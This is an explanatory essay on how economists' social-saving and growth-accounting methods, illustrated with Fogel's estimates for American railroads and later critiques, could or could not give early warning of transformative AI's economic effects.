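# Social savings and growth accounting as tools for forecasting transformative AI

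## What the two methods measure and what forecasters want from them

Economists use social savings and growth accounting to measure how much a technology has contributed to an economy. A technology's social saving is how much more it would have cost to do everything people used it for if it had not been available. Economists usually express it as a share of national income. Growth accounting divides output growth into the contributions of labour, each kind of capital, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined.

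Both methods come from the study of the past. The economic historian Robert Fogel devised the social saving in the early 1960s to work out what railroads had been worth to the United States. Growth accounting is a little older. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) traces its rise to American research on long-run trends in the 1950s. In its most famous early result, Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that technological change accounted for seven-eighths of the rise in American labour productivity between 1909 and 1949.

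People who forecast AI instead want to know whether such figures could show that transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, is coming, and how many years in advance. They also encounter the reverse argument, that any transformation must be far off because AI's measured contribution is small. Whether that inference holds depends on what the figures measure and on how large they were in the early years of technologies that later proved important.

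### What counts as transformative

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, has used the term "transformative AI" since 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who encountered this definition took it too lightly because it reminded them of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. To show the size of change intended, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is much larger than the changes associated with the Black Death or the two world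 wars.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned the comparison into a growth rate. World output grew by about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and about 1 per cent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Cotra therefore counts software as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times faster. The world economy now grows by 2 to 3 per cent a year, so the threshold is 20 to 30 per cent, a figure Tom Davidson repeats in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. Output doubles in 23 years at 3 per cent growth, in just under four years at 20 per cent, and in a little over two and a half years at 30 per cent.

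Cotra's definition refers to the tenfold acceleration that would happen if people used the software everywhere it would be profitable to use it. Software could meet the definition in a year when the national accounts showed ordinary growth, because firms had not yet adopted it.

Other definitions drop the condition and refer to actual growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds after a crash. They estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth by the end of this century.

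*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a much lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it requires AI to raise TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Crafts and Woltjer's figures for the United States imply an average of about 1.5 per cent a year between 1890 and 1990, after an allowance for education, so the threshold would be somewhere between 4.6 and 7.7 per cent. But it depends heavily on the years chosen for the average. American TFP grew by 2.27 per cent a year in 1913–1950 and by 0.56 per cent in 1974–1990. The earlier rate is four times the later one, so it would meet the lower end of the threshold if 1974–1990 were the baseline.

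### The social saving

Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines the measure as how much extra society would have to pay, without an innovation, to do what it did after the innovation. In symbols:

SS = (P₀ − P₁) × Q₁

P₀ is the price of the old way of doing the job, P₁ is the price of the new way, and Q₁ is the quantity people buy once the new way exists. The formula should strictly use costs, but historians seldom have them, so they use prices and assume enough competition to keep prices close to costs.

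In an invented country with a national income of $20 billion, couriers used to charge $10 to deliver a parcel. A new sorting system cut the price to $6, and people now send 100 million parcels a year. The social saving is $4 × 100 million, or $400 million, which is 2 per cent of national income. This figure is an upper bound, because people would have sent fewer than 100 million parcels at $10.

The calculation compares the real economy with a counterfactual, an imagined economy without the technology. In this example, the counterfactual is the same country sending the same parcels by the old method. The hard part is estimating P₀, the price people would have paid in the counterfactual, because it can't be observed.

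A social saving need not appear in GDP. Leunig gives the example of a railway that shortens leisure trips. A historian can value the time travellers save and include it in the social saving, but statisticians don't count it as output. AI could likewise benefit people greatly without changing measured growth.

### The growth-accounting equation

In its simplest form the equation is:

ΔY/Y = a × ΔK/K + (1 − a) × ΔL/L + ΔA/A

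The term on the left is the growth rate of output. ΔK/K is the growth rate of capital, such as machines and buildings, and *a* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, commonly about a third. ΔL/L is the growth rate of labour, best counted in hours, and 1 − *a* is labour's share. The income shares serve as weights because, in a competitive economy, a firm pays each input what an extra unit of it adds to output. ΔA/A is the growth of TFP, which economists can't observe directly, so they measure the other terms and take TFP growth to be what remains.

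Subtracting labour growth from both sides gives growth in output per worker, which comes from TFP and capital deepening. The research organisation RAND describes capital deepening as workers gaining access to better machines, tools, software and infrastructure.

Crafts and Woltjer report figures for Britain between 1830 and 1860 that illustrate the equation, with land as a third input. Capital grew by 2.9 per cent a year and had a weight of 0.35, so it contributed 1.02 percentage points to output growth. Labour contributed 0.55 points and land 0.02. Output grew by 2.3 per cent a year, which leaves 0.71 points for TFP.

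Because TFP is a remainder, it includes every error made elsewhere in the calculation. It also includes the effects of things that have little to do with technology, such as a better allocation of workers between industries or the discovery of natural resources. Crafts and Woltjer show how large the errors can be. Older estimates put British output growth in 1800–1830, during the Industrial Revolution, at 2.7 per cent a year and TFP growth at 1.45 per cent. Historians later found that these estimates relied on an unsuitable deflator, the price index that converts spending into real output. The current estimates are 1.6 per cent for output growth and 0.37 per cent for TFP growth, so the correction removed about three-quarters of the estimated TFP growth.

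### From one industry to the whole economy

To isolate a single technology, economists split the equation further. They separate the capital that embodies the technology (computers, say) from all other capital, and TFP growth in the industry that makes it from TFP growth everywhere else. They still weight each kind of capital by its share of income, but they weight the productivity terms by the industry's gross sales divided by GDP, as the economist Evsey Domar proposed in 1961.

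Domar weights add up to one or more, because industries sell to each other as well as to final buyers. Suppose an economy's only final product is bread, worth $100, and the bakers buy $40 of flour from millers. GDP is $100, since the price of the bread already includes the flour. The bakers' Domar weight is 1 and the millers' is 0.4. If both become 1 per cent more productive, total output rises by 1.4 per cent, because the bakers gain from their own improvement and also from cheaper flour.

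Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that these are the right weights. Hulten's theorem holds that in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by that gain times the industry's Domar weight. For example, if an industry with sales equal to 5 per cent of GDP becomes 1 per cent more productive, it can make the same output with 1 per cent fewer inputs. Those inputs are worth 0.05 per cent of GDP, and other industries can use them. Moving workers and machines around in response adds almost nothing more, because in an efficient economy they were already about as valuable where they were as they would have been elsewhere.

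The proof assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale, and a fixed total supply of labour and capital. The result also applies only to small changes, which limits its use in forecasting transformative AI.

### Where the two measures agree

The social saving and the growth accounts look like different kinds of number. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, shows that they share a core. Divide the social saving by GDP and rearrange:

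SS/GDP = (P₀/P₁ − 1) × (P₁Q₁/GDP)

If wages and the return on capital have not changed, the price of delivering a parcel can fall only because each delivery uses fewer inputs. The proportional gain in productivity is then exactly P₀/P₁ − 1. The other bracket is the industry's sales divided by GDP, its Domar weight. So the social saving, as a share of GDP, equals the technology's TFP gain times its Domar weight. In the invented country, productivity in parcel delivery rises by two-thirds (10/6 − 1). The industry's sales are $600 million, or 3 per cent of national income, so the social saving is two-thirds of 3 per cent, the same 2 per cent as before.

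A growth accountant would also count the return on capital as part of the technology's contribution. Say the couriers spent $1 billion on sorting machines that earn a normal return of $100 million a year, or 0.5 per cent of national income. Adding that return brings the total contribution to 2.5 per cent. Fogel would have left it out, because without the sorting system investors would have put the $1 billion into something else and earned about the same return.

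The two methods treat the machines differently because they have different purposes. A social saving measures how much faster the economy grew than it would have without the technology. Growth accounting divides the growth that did occur among its sources, with no assumption about what investors would otherwise have done. Leunig explains that, in ordinary conditions, a full growth-accounting estimate exceeds the social saving, which equals the contribution of the technology's own TFP.

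Neither treatment of capital is reliable for a technology that changes how much people invest in total. Fogel assumes that the same money would have earned the same return elsewhere. Hulten, by contrast, notes that higher productivity can raise output and that people invest some of the extra, so part of the capital in the accounts may exist only because productivity rose. Hulten's adjustment for this effect raised productivity's share of American growth between 1948 and 1966 from 34 per cent to almost 64 per cent. If AI made investment far more profitable than the alternatives, a social saving calculated in Fogel's way would leave out much of AI's effect.

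Crafts's equivalence also depends on a closed economy, where the people who make a technology and the people who use it live in the same country. British cotton is the classic exception, because Britain exported about half of its output while the price collapsed, so foreign buyers took much of the benefit. Crafts cites the historian Knick Harley's calculation that Britain itself gained a little over 11 per cent of income in 1841, against 25 per cent if one values the industry's output without allowing for the fall in export prices. Ireland in the 1990s is a more extreme case. By growth accounting, computing and telecommunications added 3.82 percentage points a year to Irish growth in 1995–2000, most of it from making equipment for export. Crafts reports a social saving from using the technology of only 0.39 points a year over 1992–1999. A country that sold most of its AI abroad would show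 the same kind of gap between growth accounting and social savings.

Both methods omit spillovers, the unpriced gains to people or firms other than a technology's makers and direct buyers. Crafts considers this omission and the poor treatment of wholly new goods the most serious weaknesses of both methods.

### How large the numbers would have to be

Hulten's theorem can be used to calculate how fast the AI industry's productivity would have to grow to meet Cotra's definition. Suppose that the industry's sales equal 5 per cent of GDP and that its productivity growth alone must add 20 percentage points to annual growth. Dividing 20 by 0.05 gives 400 per cent, so the industry would have to become five times as productive every year. After a decade, its unit costs would have fallen by a factor of almost ten million.

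| Domar weight | Productivity growth needed to add 1 point to GDP growth | Productivity growth needed to add 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 59% a year | 1,176% a year |
| 5% | 20% a year | 400% a year |
| 20% | 5% a year | 100% a year |
| 50% | 2% a year | 40% a year |
| 100% | 1% a year | 20% a year |

The top row shows the weight that Crafts and Woltjer give for steam engines in Britain in 1830, about six decades after James Watt's patent. No conceivable improvement in steam engines that year could have raised British growth by 20 percentage points.

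These figures apply a rule for small changes to changes far too large for it, which overstates the technology's effect. Adding up many small steps, with the weight held at 5 per cent throughout, raises the required gain for a single year from fivefold to about 38-fold. Even holding the weight at 5 per cent is a strong assumption. When a price falls by four-fifths, buyers must buy five times as much just to keep their spending constant. If they buy less than that, the industry's share of the economy shrinks as the industry improves, and each further improvement adds less to growth.

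So an industry's weight in the economy matters at least as much as how fast it improves. An industry at 5 per cent of GDP can improve at an unprecedented rate while the whole economy grows at a normal one. Growth of 20 or 30 per cent through this channel requires AI, or the industries it makes more productive, to account for a large share of all spending.

AI could also raise growth through the capital term. With capital's share of income at one-third and labour constant, the capital stock would have to grow by 60 per cent a year to add 20 percentage points to output growth. If machines could do nearly all the work, and capital's share rose to 90 per cent, capital growth of 22 per cent a year would be enough. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* treats this as a key example of transformation, in which the supply of labour no longer limits output and machines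 multiply and improve themselves. TFP might play only a modest part in such growth, so an observer who tracked only AI's own TFP contribution, or its social saving, could miss most of it.

### Three uses for the same arithmetic

Economists built these tools to measure the past. The prices and quantities are at least partly on record, and the historian has to estimate only the counterfactual price. Crafts and Woltjer value the results as a check on over-enthusiastic claims about particular inventions.

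To project forward, forecasters keep the formulas but replace the historical records with guesses. One forecast collected in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that they account for about 60 per cent of the economy by wages. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of 18 per cent over ten years. Cunningham also records a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years and growth reaches 18 per cent a year. The results differ almost entirely because the forecasters make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, and growth accounting cannot determine which assumption is right.

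Early warning is the most demanding use, because the signal has to stand out from ordinary variation while there is still time to act. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's contribution to growth doubles every year. It would rise from 1 percentage point to 20 in a little over four years. But American TFP growth has varied by well over 1 point in the past, so an analyst might need another year or two of data to be confident that anything had changed, and by then up to half of the warning time would be gone.

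The statistics are also slow to show change. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), calls GDP growth a lagging indicator "at best", and Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect that signs of transformation will be hard to see in current statistics. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that humanity could lose its chance to prevent a disaster before growth picks up.

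The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks twelve indicators, including TFP growth, for signs that AI is transforming the economy. In its update of July 1, 2026, it found no decisive evidence of transformation and no break in productivity growth. Twelve days later, the lab announced a statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, that called for urgent preparation for the economic effects of far more powerful AI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, was one of the organisers. The signatories based their warning on how capable AI systems are becoming, while the lab's productivity data still looked normal.

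## Fogel's estimate for American railroads in 1890

Around 1960, most economic historians believed that the United States could not have grown as it did in the nineteenth century without railroads. A well-known 1944 article by Leland Jenks had presented the railroad as the most important innovation of the period. Christopher Savage thought that Americans could hardly have settled the West without railroads. W. W. Rostow called them "historically the most powerful single initiator of take-offs". By "take-off" he meant the start of self-sustaining economic growth. According to the economic historian Lance Davis, Fogel began his research expecting to confirm this view of railroads.

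In 1851–52 American boats carried six times as much freight as railroads, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, pointed out that a technology can take over a market without being worth much. Suppose a Chicago wheat merchant makes nine cents on a bushel that sells for ninety. If railroads charge two cents a bushel less than boats, switching to rail raises the merchant's profit by 22 per cent, so all the merchants switch. The boats lose all their wheat, but the country saves only about $3.3 million a year, compared with a gross national product (GNP, a close relative of GDP) of about $12 billion in 1890. A historian can infer from the switch alone that rail was cheaper, but not by how much.

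Rostow had also argued that railroads created modern industry by buying its iron, coal and machinery. Fogel tested this in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). As Davis reports, railroads accounted for 17 per cent of the change in iron output during Rostow's take-off period of 1843–1860, and for less than 3 per cent of the change in manufacturing as a whole. In 1860 Americans added as much value by making iron stoves as by making iron rails. That left cheap transport, which the social saving measures, as the main way railroads could have been indispensable.

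### Long-distance trade in farm goods

By 1890 the Midwest supplied much of the food eaten in the East and South. Fogel looked at the wheat, corn, beef and pork sent from Midwestern markets such as Chicago to about ninety cities in those regions, and asked how much more it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places by boat and wagon.

Freight charges were lower by water than by rail. The average ton of grain travelled 1,044 miles by rail at 0.434 cents a mile, which comes to $4.53. By water it would have travelled 1,574 miles, because rivers and canals wind, but at 0.139 cents a mile the charge would have been only $2.19. With meat included, shippers would have paid $38 million less in freight charges without railroads. They used railroads anyway because water transport had other costs, which Fogel estimated one by one.

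| Item | Extra cost without railroads ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the water | 6 |
| Moving goods from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Holding larger stocks | 48 |
| Wagon haulage to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Tax-funded canals and river works | 18 |
| **Social saving** | **70** |

The largest item is the cost of slow boats and of water routes that were closed for five months a year. Earlier writers had treated these drawbacks as decisive without estimating their cost. Fogel reasoned that merchants could have coped by keeping more food in eastern warehouses. He allowed one month's stock for slower travel and five for the winter, which together equal half a year's trade, worth $297 million. Interest on that sum at 6 per cent is $18 million, and storage adds another $30 million.

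The total of $70 million was 0.6 per cent of GNP, though Fogel rounded it to "about 1 per cent" in his 1962 paper. He calculated that a loss of 1 per cent would have set the economy back by about three months. Even if the railroads had carried everything for free, the saving would have reached only $158 million, or 1.3 per cent of GNP. This limit was low because water transport was cheap, and a new technology can't save more than the old one would have cost.

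The estimate is rougher than it looks in the table. The distances come from a sample of thirty routes. Fogel planned to find the cheapest routes with linear programming, a mathematical technique for minimising costs, but Davis notes that Fogel never solved the problem and instead assumed the solution.

Fogel also worked out what the railroads would have saved if wagons had been the only alternative. Wagons cost about 25 cents per ton-mile, so hauling 12.7 million tons of grain 900 miles would have cost $2.86 billion. Adding livestock and road upkeep raises the figure to about $4 billion, more than a third of GNP. The social saving for the same trade in the same year is therefore almost sixty times as large when the alternative is wagons instead of boats.

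The method also fails when the alternative is so expensive that no one would use it, as with wagons. Sending a ton of corn 900 miles at 25 cents per ton-mile would have cost $225, and the corn sold for $13 in Chicago. The $4 billion estimate is 43 per cent more than the entire income of American agriculture, but a country can't lose more from the end of a trade than the trade was worth.

### Trade within regions and the imagined canals

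Wagons mattered much more on the short trips from farms to Midwestern markets, because many farms were far from navigable water. In the book, Fogel estimated the social saving on these trips in two ways. His alpha estimate is the extra cost of moving all the same produce without railroads. His beta estimate uses land values instead. Without railroads, farmers would have abandoned land too far from water, and the loss on that land could not exceed its rent.

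Davis reports that alpha, which Fogel calculated only for a sample of counties in the North Atlantic states, came to 2.8 per cent of GNP, and beta came to 2.1 per cent. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) breaks down the beta figure. Land more than 40 miles from a navigable waterway earned about $154 million a year in rent, and Fogel counted all of it as lost. Farmers on the remaining land would have paid up to $94 million more for haulage.

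But Americans without railroads would presumably have dug more canals. Fogel designed 37 canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that he thought would have covered their costs. Leunig describes him planning routes and gradients from detailed maps, as a canal engineer would. With these canals and some better roads, alpha falls to 1.2 per cent of GNP and beta to 1.0 per cent.

Finally, Fogel extended the results to all other freight, which Leunig calls a rather crude extrapolation, and got a total of at most 4.7 per cent of GNP. People quote several of these figures as the value of American railroads, although they cover different things.

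| Share of GNP, 1890 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | Long-distance trade in farm goods |
| 1.8% | All trade in farm goods, with the imagined canals and better roads |
| 2.7% | All trade in farm goods, with only the existing waterways and roads |
| 4.7% | All freight, but no passengers |

The 2.7 per cent is the sum of 0.6 for long-distance trade and the beta estimate of 2.1. It is often cited as Fogel's estimate for railroads in general. The Becker Friedman Institute, for example, compares it with a much newer estimate of 25 per cent, which includes gains that Fogel left out. For the railroads as a whole, 4.7 per cent is a better summary of what he found. That figure excludes passengers' savings, which the economists J. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton put at 2.6 per cent of GNP, including the value of passengers' time.

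A social saving of 4.7 per cent of GNP, spread over the sixty years after American railroads began in about 1830, comes to less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Nobody could have detected an effect that small in the growth rate, even with modern statistics.

### Railways in other countries

If the alternative matters this much, railways should have been worth more in countries without good water transport. The freight estimates that Crafts collects mostly fit this pattern.

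| Country | Year | Social saving (% of GNP) |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1910 | 31.5 |
| Argentina | 1913 | 26.0 |
| Brazil | 1913 | 18.0 |
| England and Wales | 1890 | 10.2 |
| India | 1900 | 9.0 |
| Spain | 1912 | 7.0 |
| United States | 1890 | 4.7 |

Mexican railways replaced mules and carts, whereas English ones competed with canals and coastal ships. As late as 1910, ships carried almost 60 per cent of Britain's domestic freight, measured in ton-miles. Mexico's figure is also close to Fogel's estimate for American farm trade if wagons had been the only alternative to rail.

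Leunig warns against reading such a table as a ranking. Different historians made the estimates, each to answer a question about one country, using different years and assumptions. The cost of moving goods without railways is especially open to judgement. One historian published two estimates for Brazil in 1913, one above 40 per cent and the other half as large. For Spain, Crafts lists a 1983 estimate of 18.5 per cent, but adds that Alfonso Herranz-Loncán later found a much smaller gap between road and rail prices, which cut the figure to the 7.0 per cent shown here. Leunig cites still later work by Herranz-Loncán that puts it at 11 per cent.

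Not all the figures fit the explanation. Leunig lists savings of 4.6 per cent for Russia in 1907, 4.8 per cent for Colombia in 1924 and 0.5 per cent for China in 1933. These countries may have had better waterways than Mexico, but they may also have built too few railways, run them badly or had less to trade. A small social saving can mean that the old technology was good or that people barely used the new one.

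The estimates differ much less when researchers use the same method for every country. *The growth contribution of colonial Indian railways in comparative perspective* (Bogart, Chaudhary and Herranz-Loncán, 2024) applied growth accounting to six economies for 1860–1912, counting passengers and capital as well as freight. Railways added 0.24 percentage points a year to growth in income per head in India, 0.23 in Brazil, 0.29 in Mexico and 0.35 in Argentina. Mexico's railways look three and a half times as valuable as India's in the table above, but only about a fifth more valuable by this method. The older Indian figure of 9 per cent is hard to assess because its author gave no details of the data or assumptions behind it.

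Bogart and colleagues confirm that the gain from railways depends on the transport they replaced. India's transport before the railways was very inefficient, which raised the gain from replacing it. But freight revenue was a smaller share of the economy in India than in Argentina, which reduced the gain. In the formula from the previous section, India had a large price ratio and a small Domar weight.

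### Objections to the estimate

Fogel used prices in place of costs. The economist Peter McClelland objected that if a price falls and the cost doesn't, buyers gain only what sellers lose. Using prices could make the saving look too large or too small. A cartel set the railroads' wheat rates, so the rates were probably above cost, which would make the saving look too small. Fogel (1979) replied in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* that if railroads had charged only what it cost them to carry an extra ton, the saving on farm goods would have risen from 1.78 to 1.93 per cent of GNP.

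There is little sign that boat operators overcharged, which would have made the saving from railroads look too large. At the start of 1883, New York's canals had 4,749 registered boats and almost as many owners. A state report blamed the boatmen's troubles on their failure to band together and act like a monopoly. If anything, canal users paid too little, since state and private canals earned only 1.3 per cent a year on what they had cost to build. Fogel had already added $18 million to the cost of water transport to account for this.

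McClelland also doubted that the waterways could have taken on the railroads' freight at 1890 rates. The likely bottleneck was the Erie Canal, which linked the Great Lakes to New York. It carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and could carry 10 million, but Fogel thought its traffic could have reached about 13 million without railroads. Fogel answered that New York's later Barge Canal had ample capacity for this traffic. He also calculated that doubling the construction cost of the imagined canals would have raised the saving on farm goods only from 1.8 to 1.9 per cent of GNP.

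It is less clear whether anyone would have built the canals Fogel imagined. Paul David calculated that they would have returned more than 50 per cent a year to society, which suggests that people would at least have wanted them. But private builders would not have collected all of that return. Swisher (2017), in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, modelled an economy in which profit-seeking firms decide which canals to dig. Without railroads, the firms dig more canals than Fogel imagined but leave many places cut off, and output in 1861 is 45 per cent lower than it actually was.

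Most of the difference between Swisher's 45 per cent and Fogel's estimate comes from how Swisher measures the loss. When Swisher put one of the model's canal networks into Fogel's method, the loss was below 10 per cent. The model also treats better transport as the economy's only source of growth, so Swisher regards the 45 per cent as an upper bound.

There is also some doubt about how much the canals would have helped. Fogel thought they would have offset about 30 per cent of the loss on trade within regions. Donaldson and Hornbeck got 31 per cent when they measured distances to water on digital maps, so his distance measurements were sound. But when they estimated each county's loss from more expensive routes to all its markets, the canals offset only 13 per cent of the total.

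The disagreement with Albert Fishlow is larger and remains unresolved. Fishlow studied American railroads at the same time as Fogel and estimated a saving on freight of 3.7 per cent of GNP in 1859. Railroads improved greatly over the next three decades, and Fishlow still maintained in 2000 that the figure for 1890 was at least 10 per cent, twice Fogel's. The gap is about $600 million. Leunig thinks both estimates are legitimate and concludes that neither can be authoritative.

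An important reason for such gaps is that nobody knows what wagon transport would have cost. Leunig attributes 85 per cent of Fogel's alpha saving to replacing wagons. McClelland's assumptions imply a wagon rate of 20 cents per ton-mile for 1859. *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* works back from later government surveys to 13.4 cents, and from what farmers in central Illinois charged for hauling to 6.5 cents. Even how to define the cost is open to argument, because most farmers drove their own wagons, often when they had little else to do.

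### Correcting for elastic demand

Fogel's formula assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the old price. The true gain depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price changes by one per cent. In the previous section's parcel example, the social saving counts the full $4 price cut, from $10 to $6, as a gain on every parcel. But a customer who would have paid at most $7 would have sent nothing at the old price, and gains only $1 at the new one.

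The sum of these smaller gains is the rise in consumer surplus, the amount by which what buyers would have paid exceeds what they did pay. To calculate it, let η be the elasticity, written as a positive number, and assume that it is the same at every price. If people buy Q₁ at the new price P₁, then at any other price P they buy

Q = Q₁ × (P/P₁)^(−η)

The gain is the area to the left of this demand curve between the new price and the old one, P₀. Writing φ for the price ratio P₀/P₁, integration gives

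True gain = P₁Q₁ × (φ^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

The social saving is (P₀ − P₁) × Q₁, or P₁Q₁ × (φ − 1). Dividing one by the other gives the correction:

True/naive = (φ^(1−η) − 1)/((1 − η)(φ − 1))

At η = 1 the formula gives 0/0, but its limit as η approaches 1 is ln φ/(φ − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the price halves, this is 0.693/1, so the true gain is 69 per cent of the social saving. If the price falls to a tenth, it is 2.303/9, or 26 per cent.

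| Price fall | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 100% | 83% | 69% | 50% |
| 5 to 1 | 100% | 62% | 40% | 20% |
| 10 to 1 | 100% | 48% | 26% | 10% |
| 100 to 1 | 100% | 18% | 5% | 1% |

Boyd and Walton argued in 1972 that the elasticity for rail passengers was about 1, which cut the estimated saving on passenger travel by 45 per cent. Fogel agreed in 1979 that it was time to estimate elasticities instead of assuming they were zero. He calculated that an elasticity of 1 would reduce his own estimate of the saving on farm goods by 28 per cent and Fishlow's estimate of the saving on freight by 48 per cent. Those cuts correspond to average price ratios of a little under 2 to 1 and a little over 3 to 1.

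Crafts suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the true elasticity for freight was about 0.5 and that the published savings are therefore about double the true figure. At that elasticity, the formula gives a factor of two only when the price ratio is 9 to 1. That ratio may be realistic for a country where railways replaced carts, but where they replaced canals at a ratio of 2 to 1, the published savings are only about a fifth too high.

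Because the correction is larger for larger price falls, it also narrows the gap between the savings Fogel's two alternatives imply. Wagons cost at least 25 times as much as rail, so with an elasticity of 1, the correction would leave only about 13 per cent of the social saving against wagons, reducing it from a third of GNP to less than 5 per cent. Boats cost about twice as much as rail, and the saving against them would fall from 0.6 to about 0.4 per cent of GNP. The saving against wagons would then be roughly ten times the saving against boats, instead of sixty times.

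### What an upper bound can show

Fogel could have estimated the elasticity in the 1960s, but Leunig argues that he didn't need to, because his real aim was to show that railroads were not indispensable. An overestimate suits that aim better than an accurate figure. If the saving is small even when every doubtful assumption favours the railroads, a better estimate can only make it smaller. Fogel could have concluded little from a large figure, because he could not have told how much of it came from the assumptions.

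The social saving approximates the true gain well for a modest improvement to something people already buy in quantity, which is how Fogel saw the railroad compared with the canal, but badly for a technology that makes something drastically cheaper. Suppose the price of a service falls a hundredfold and spending on it stays at 1 per cent of GDP. The social saving is 99 per cent of GDP. Constant spending implies an elasticity of 1, so the true gain is 4.6 per cent. The social saving is therefore almost useless for judging whether the service transformed the economy.

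Social savings can overstate the gain by nearly as much in real cases. For British rail passengers in 1865, the economist James Foreman-Peck estimated that the price of travel had fallen by a factor of at least 8 from the stagecoach and that the elasticity of demand was 1.3. Leunig calculates from those figures that the social saving is 4.5 times the true gain. Leunig also values Ford's production line, which cut the price of a Model T by $786 in 1916 dollars between 1909 and 1916. Ford sold 577,036 cars in 1916, so the social saving was $453 million, about 1 per cent of American GDP. But many of those buyers would not have bought a car at more than three times the price. With an elasticity of 1, the true gain would be about half the social saving.

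The figure is an upper bound only on the gains it counts. Crafts notes that rail passengers in many countries paid more than they would have paid to travel the old way, because trains were faster. If the formula uses those fares and ignores the time saved, the social saving is negative. A technology that offers something new can therefore be worth more than its social saving. The method also omits the gains David stressed, those to other industries that could grow to a more efficient size once transport was cheap.

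A forecaster must also estimate the quantity people will buy after the price has fallen, because the formula uses that quantity. Using today's quantity instead turns the upper bound into a lower one. If the price is about to fall to a tenth of its current level and the elasticity of demand is 1, a forecast based on today's quantity will be 39 per cent of the true gain, and a historian's later estimate based on the final quantity will be nearly four times the true gain. For a trade that barely exists at the old price, such as hauling corn 900 miles by wagon, the forecast will be close to zero.

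*Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* records that nineteenth-century legislators in America and Europe used such calculations to decide whether to subsidise transport projects, and that the Prussian statistician Ernst Engel published one for German railways in 1880. Even with good data, an early figure would have been a poor guide to later ones. The saving on freight in England and Wales rose from 4.1 per cent of GNP in 1865, when the main lines were already running, to 10.2 per cent in 1890. In Mexico it rose from 14.6 per cent in 1895 to 31.5 per cent in 1910.

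## Railroads estimated again with spillovers included

### David's objection and Fogel's reply

Fogel counted what the railroads saved on freight, but not the changes in the industries whose goods they carried. David (1969), in *Transport innovation and economic growth*, objected that cheap transport lets those industries grow, and that many producers' unit costs fall as they grow. A factory that can reach distant towns sells more, so its customers gain from a cheaper product as well as cheaper freight. David suggested that the total benefit could be ten times the social saving. Ten times Fogel's estimate for all freight, 4.7 per cent of GNP, would be nearly half of GNP.

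Leunig thinks the point is correct in principle but the number is very strong, since David named no industry in which it had happened. Leunig suggests one possible case, the mail-order firm Sears, whose 1897 catalogue had 786 pages and listed perhaps 40,000 products. Sears cut its costs by buying and storing goods on a huge scale. It could do this only because trains delivered quickly and reliably, which canal boats would have done poorly.

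Fogel replied in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* that economies of scale are usually much too small for this. He pointed out that David's diagram implied an indirect benefit worth about 97 per cent of the transport-using industry's output, while the social saving on farm goods in 1890 was only 6.9 per cent of farm output. Economists measure economies of scale by the percentage rise in output when a producer uses 1 per cent more of every input. Fogel cited Zvi Griliches's estimates of 1.04 to 1.13 for American manufacturing in the 1950s, and Edward Denison's remark that most economists thought the number could hardly exceed 1.2.

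Fogel estimated that without railroads, $214 million of resources would have moved from farming to transport, and farming would have shrunk by 6.9 per cent. With a scale coefficient of 1.2, farm output would have fallen by 8.2 per cent, making the loss about a fifth larger. The best case Fogel could find for David's argument was Bessemer steel, which large works made more cheaply than the small open-hearth firms that might otherwise have supplied the country. He put the extra gain at no more than $7 million, or 0.06 per cent of GNP.

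This reply assumes that farming would have lost only the resources that transport needed. If expensive freight had also kept settlers and immigrants away, farming and the rest of the economy could have shrunk far more.

Later economists put numbers on two other omissions. One is imperfect competition. When a firm charges more than its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, buyers value an extra unit at more than it costs to make. Any growth in the firm's output is then a gain in itself. Crafts gives a formula for the ratio of the full benefit to the ordinary transport benefit:

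Full benefit/transport benefit = 1 + η × (m/p)

Here η is the price elasticity of demand that the firm faces, and m/p is its markup as a share of its price. For Britain in the late 1990s the formula adds about 10 per cent. Crafts doubts that it matters much for nineteenth-century freight such as grain and coal, which many competing producers sold.

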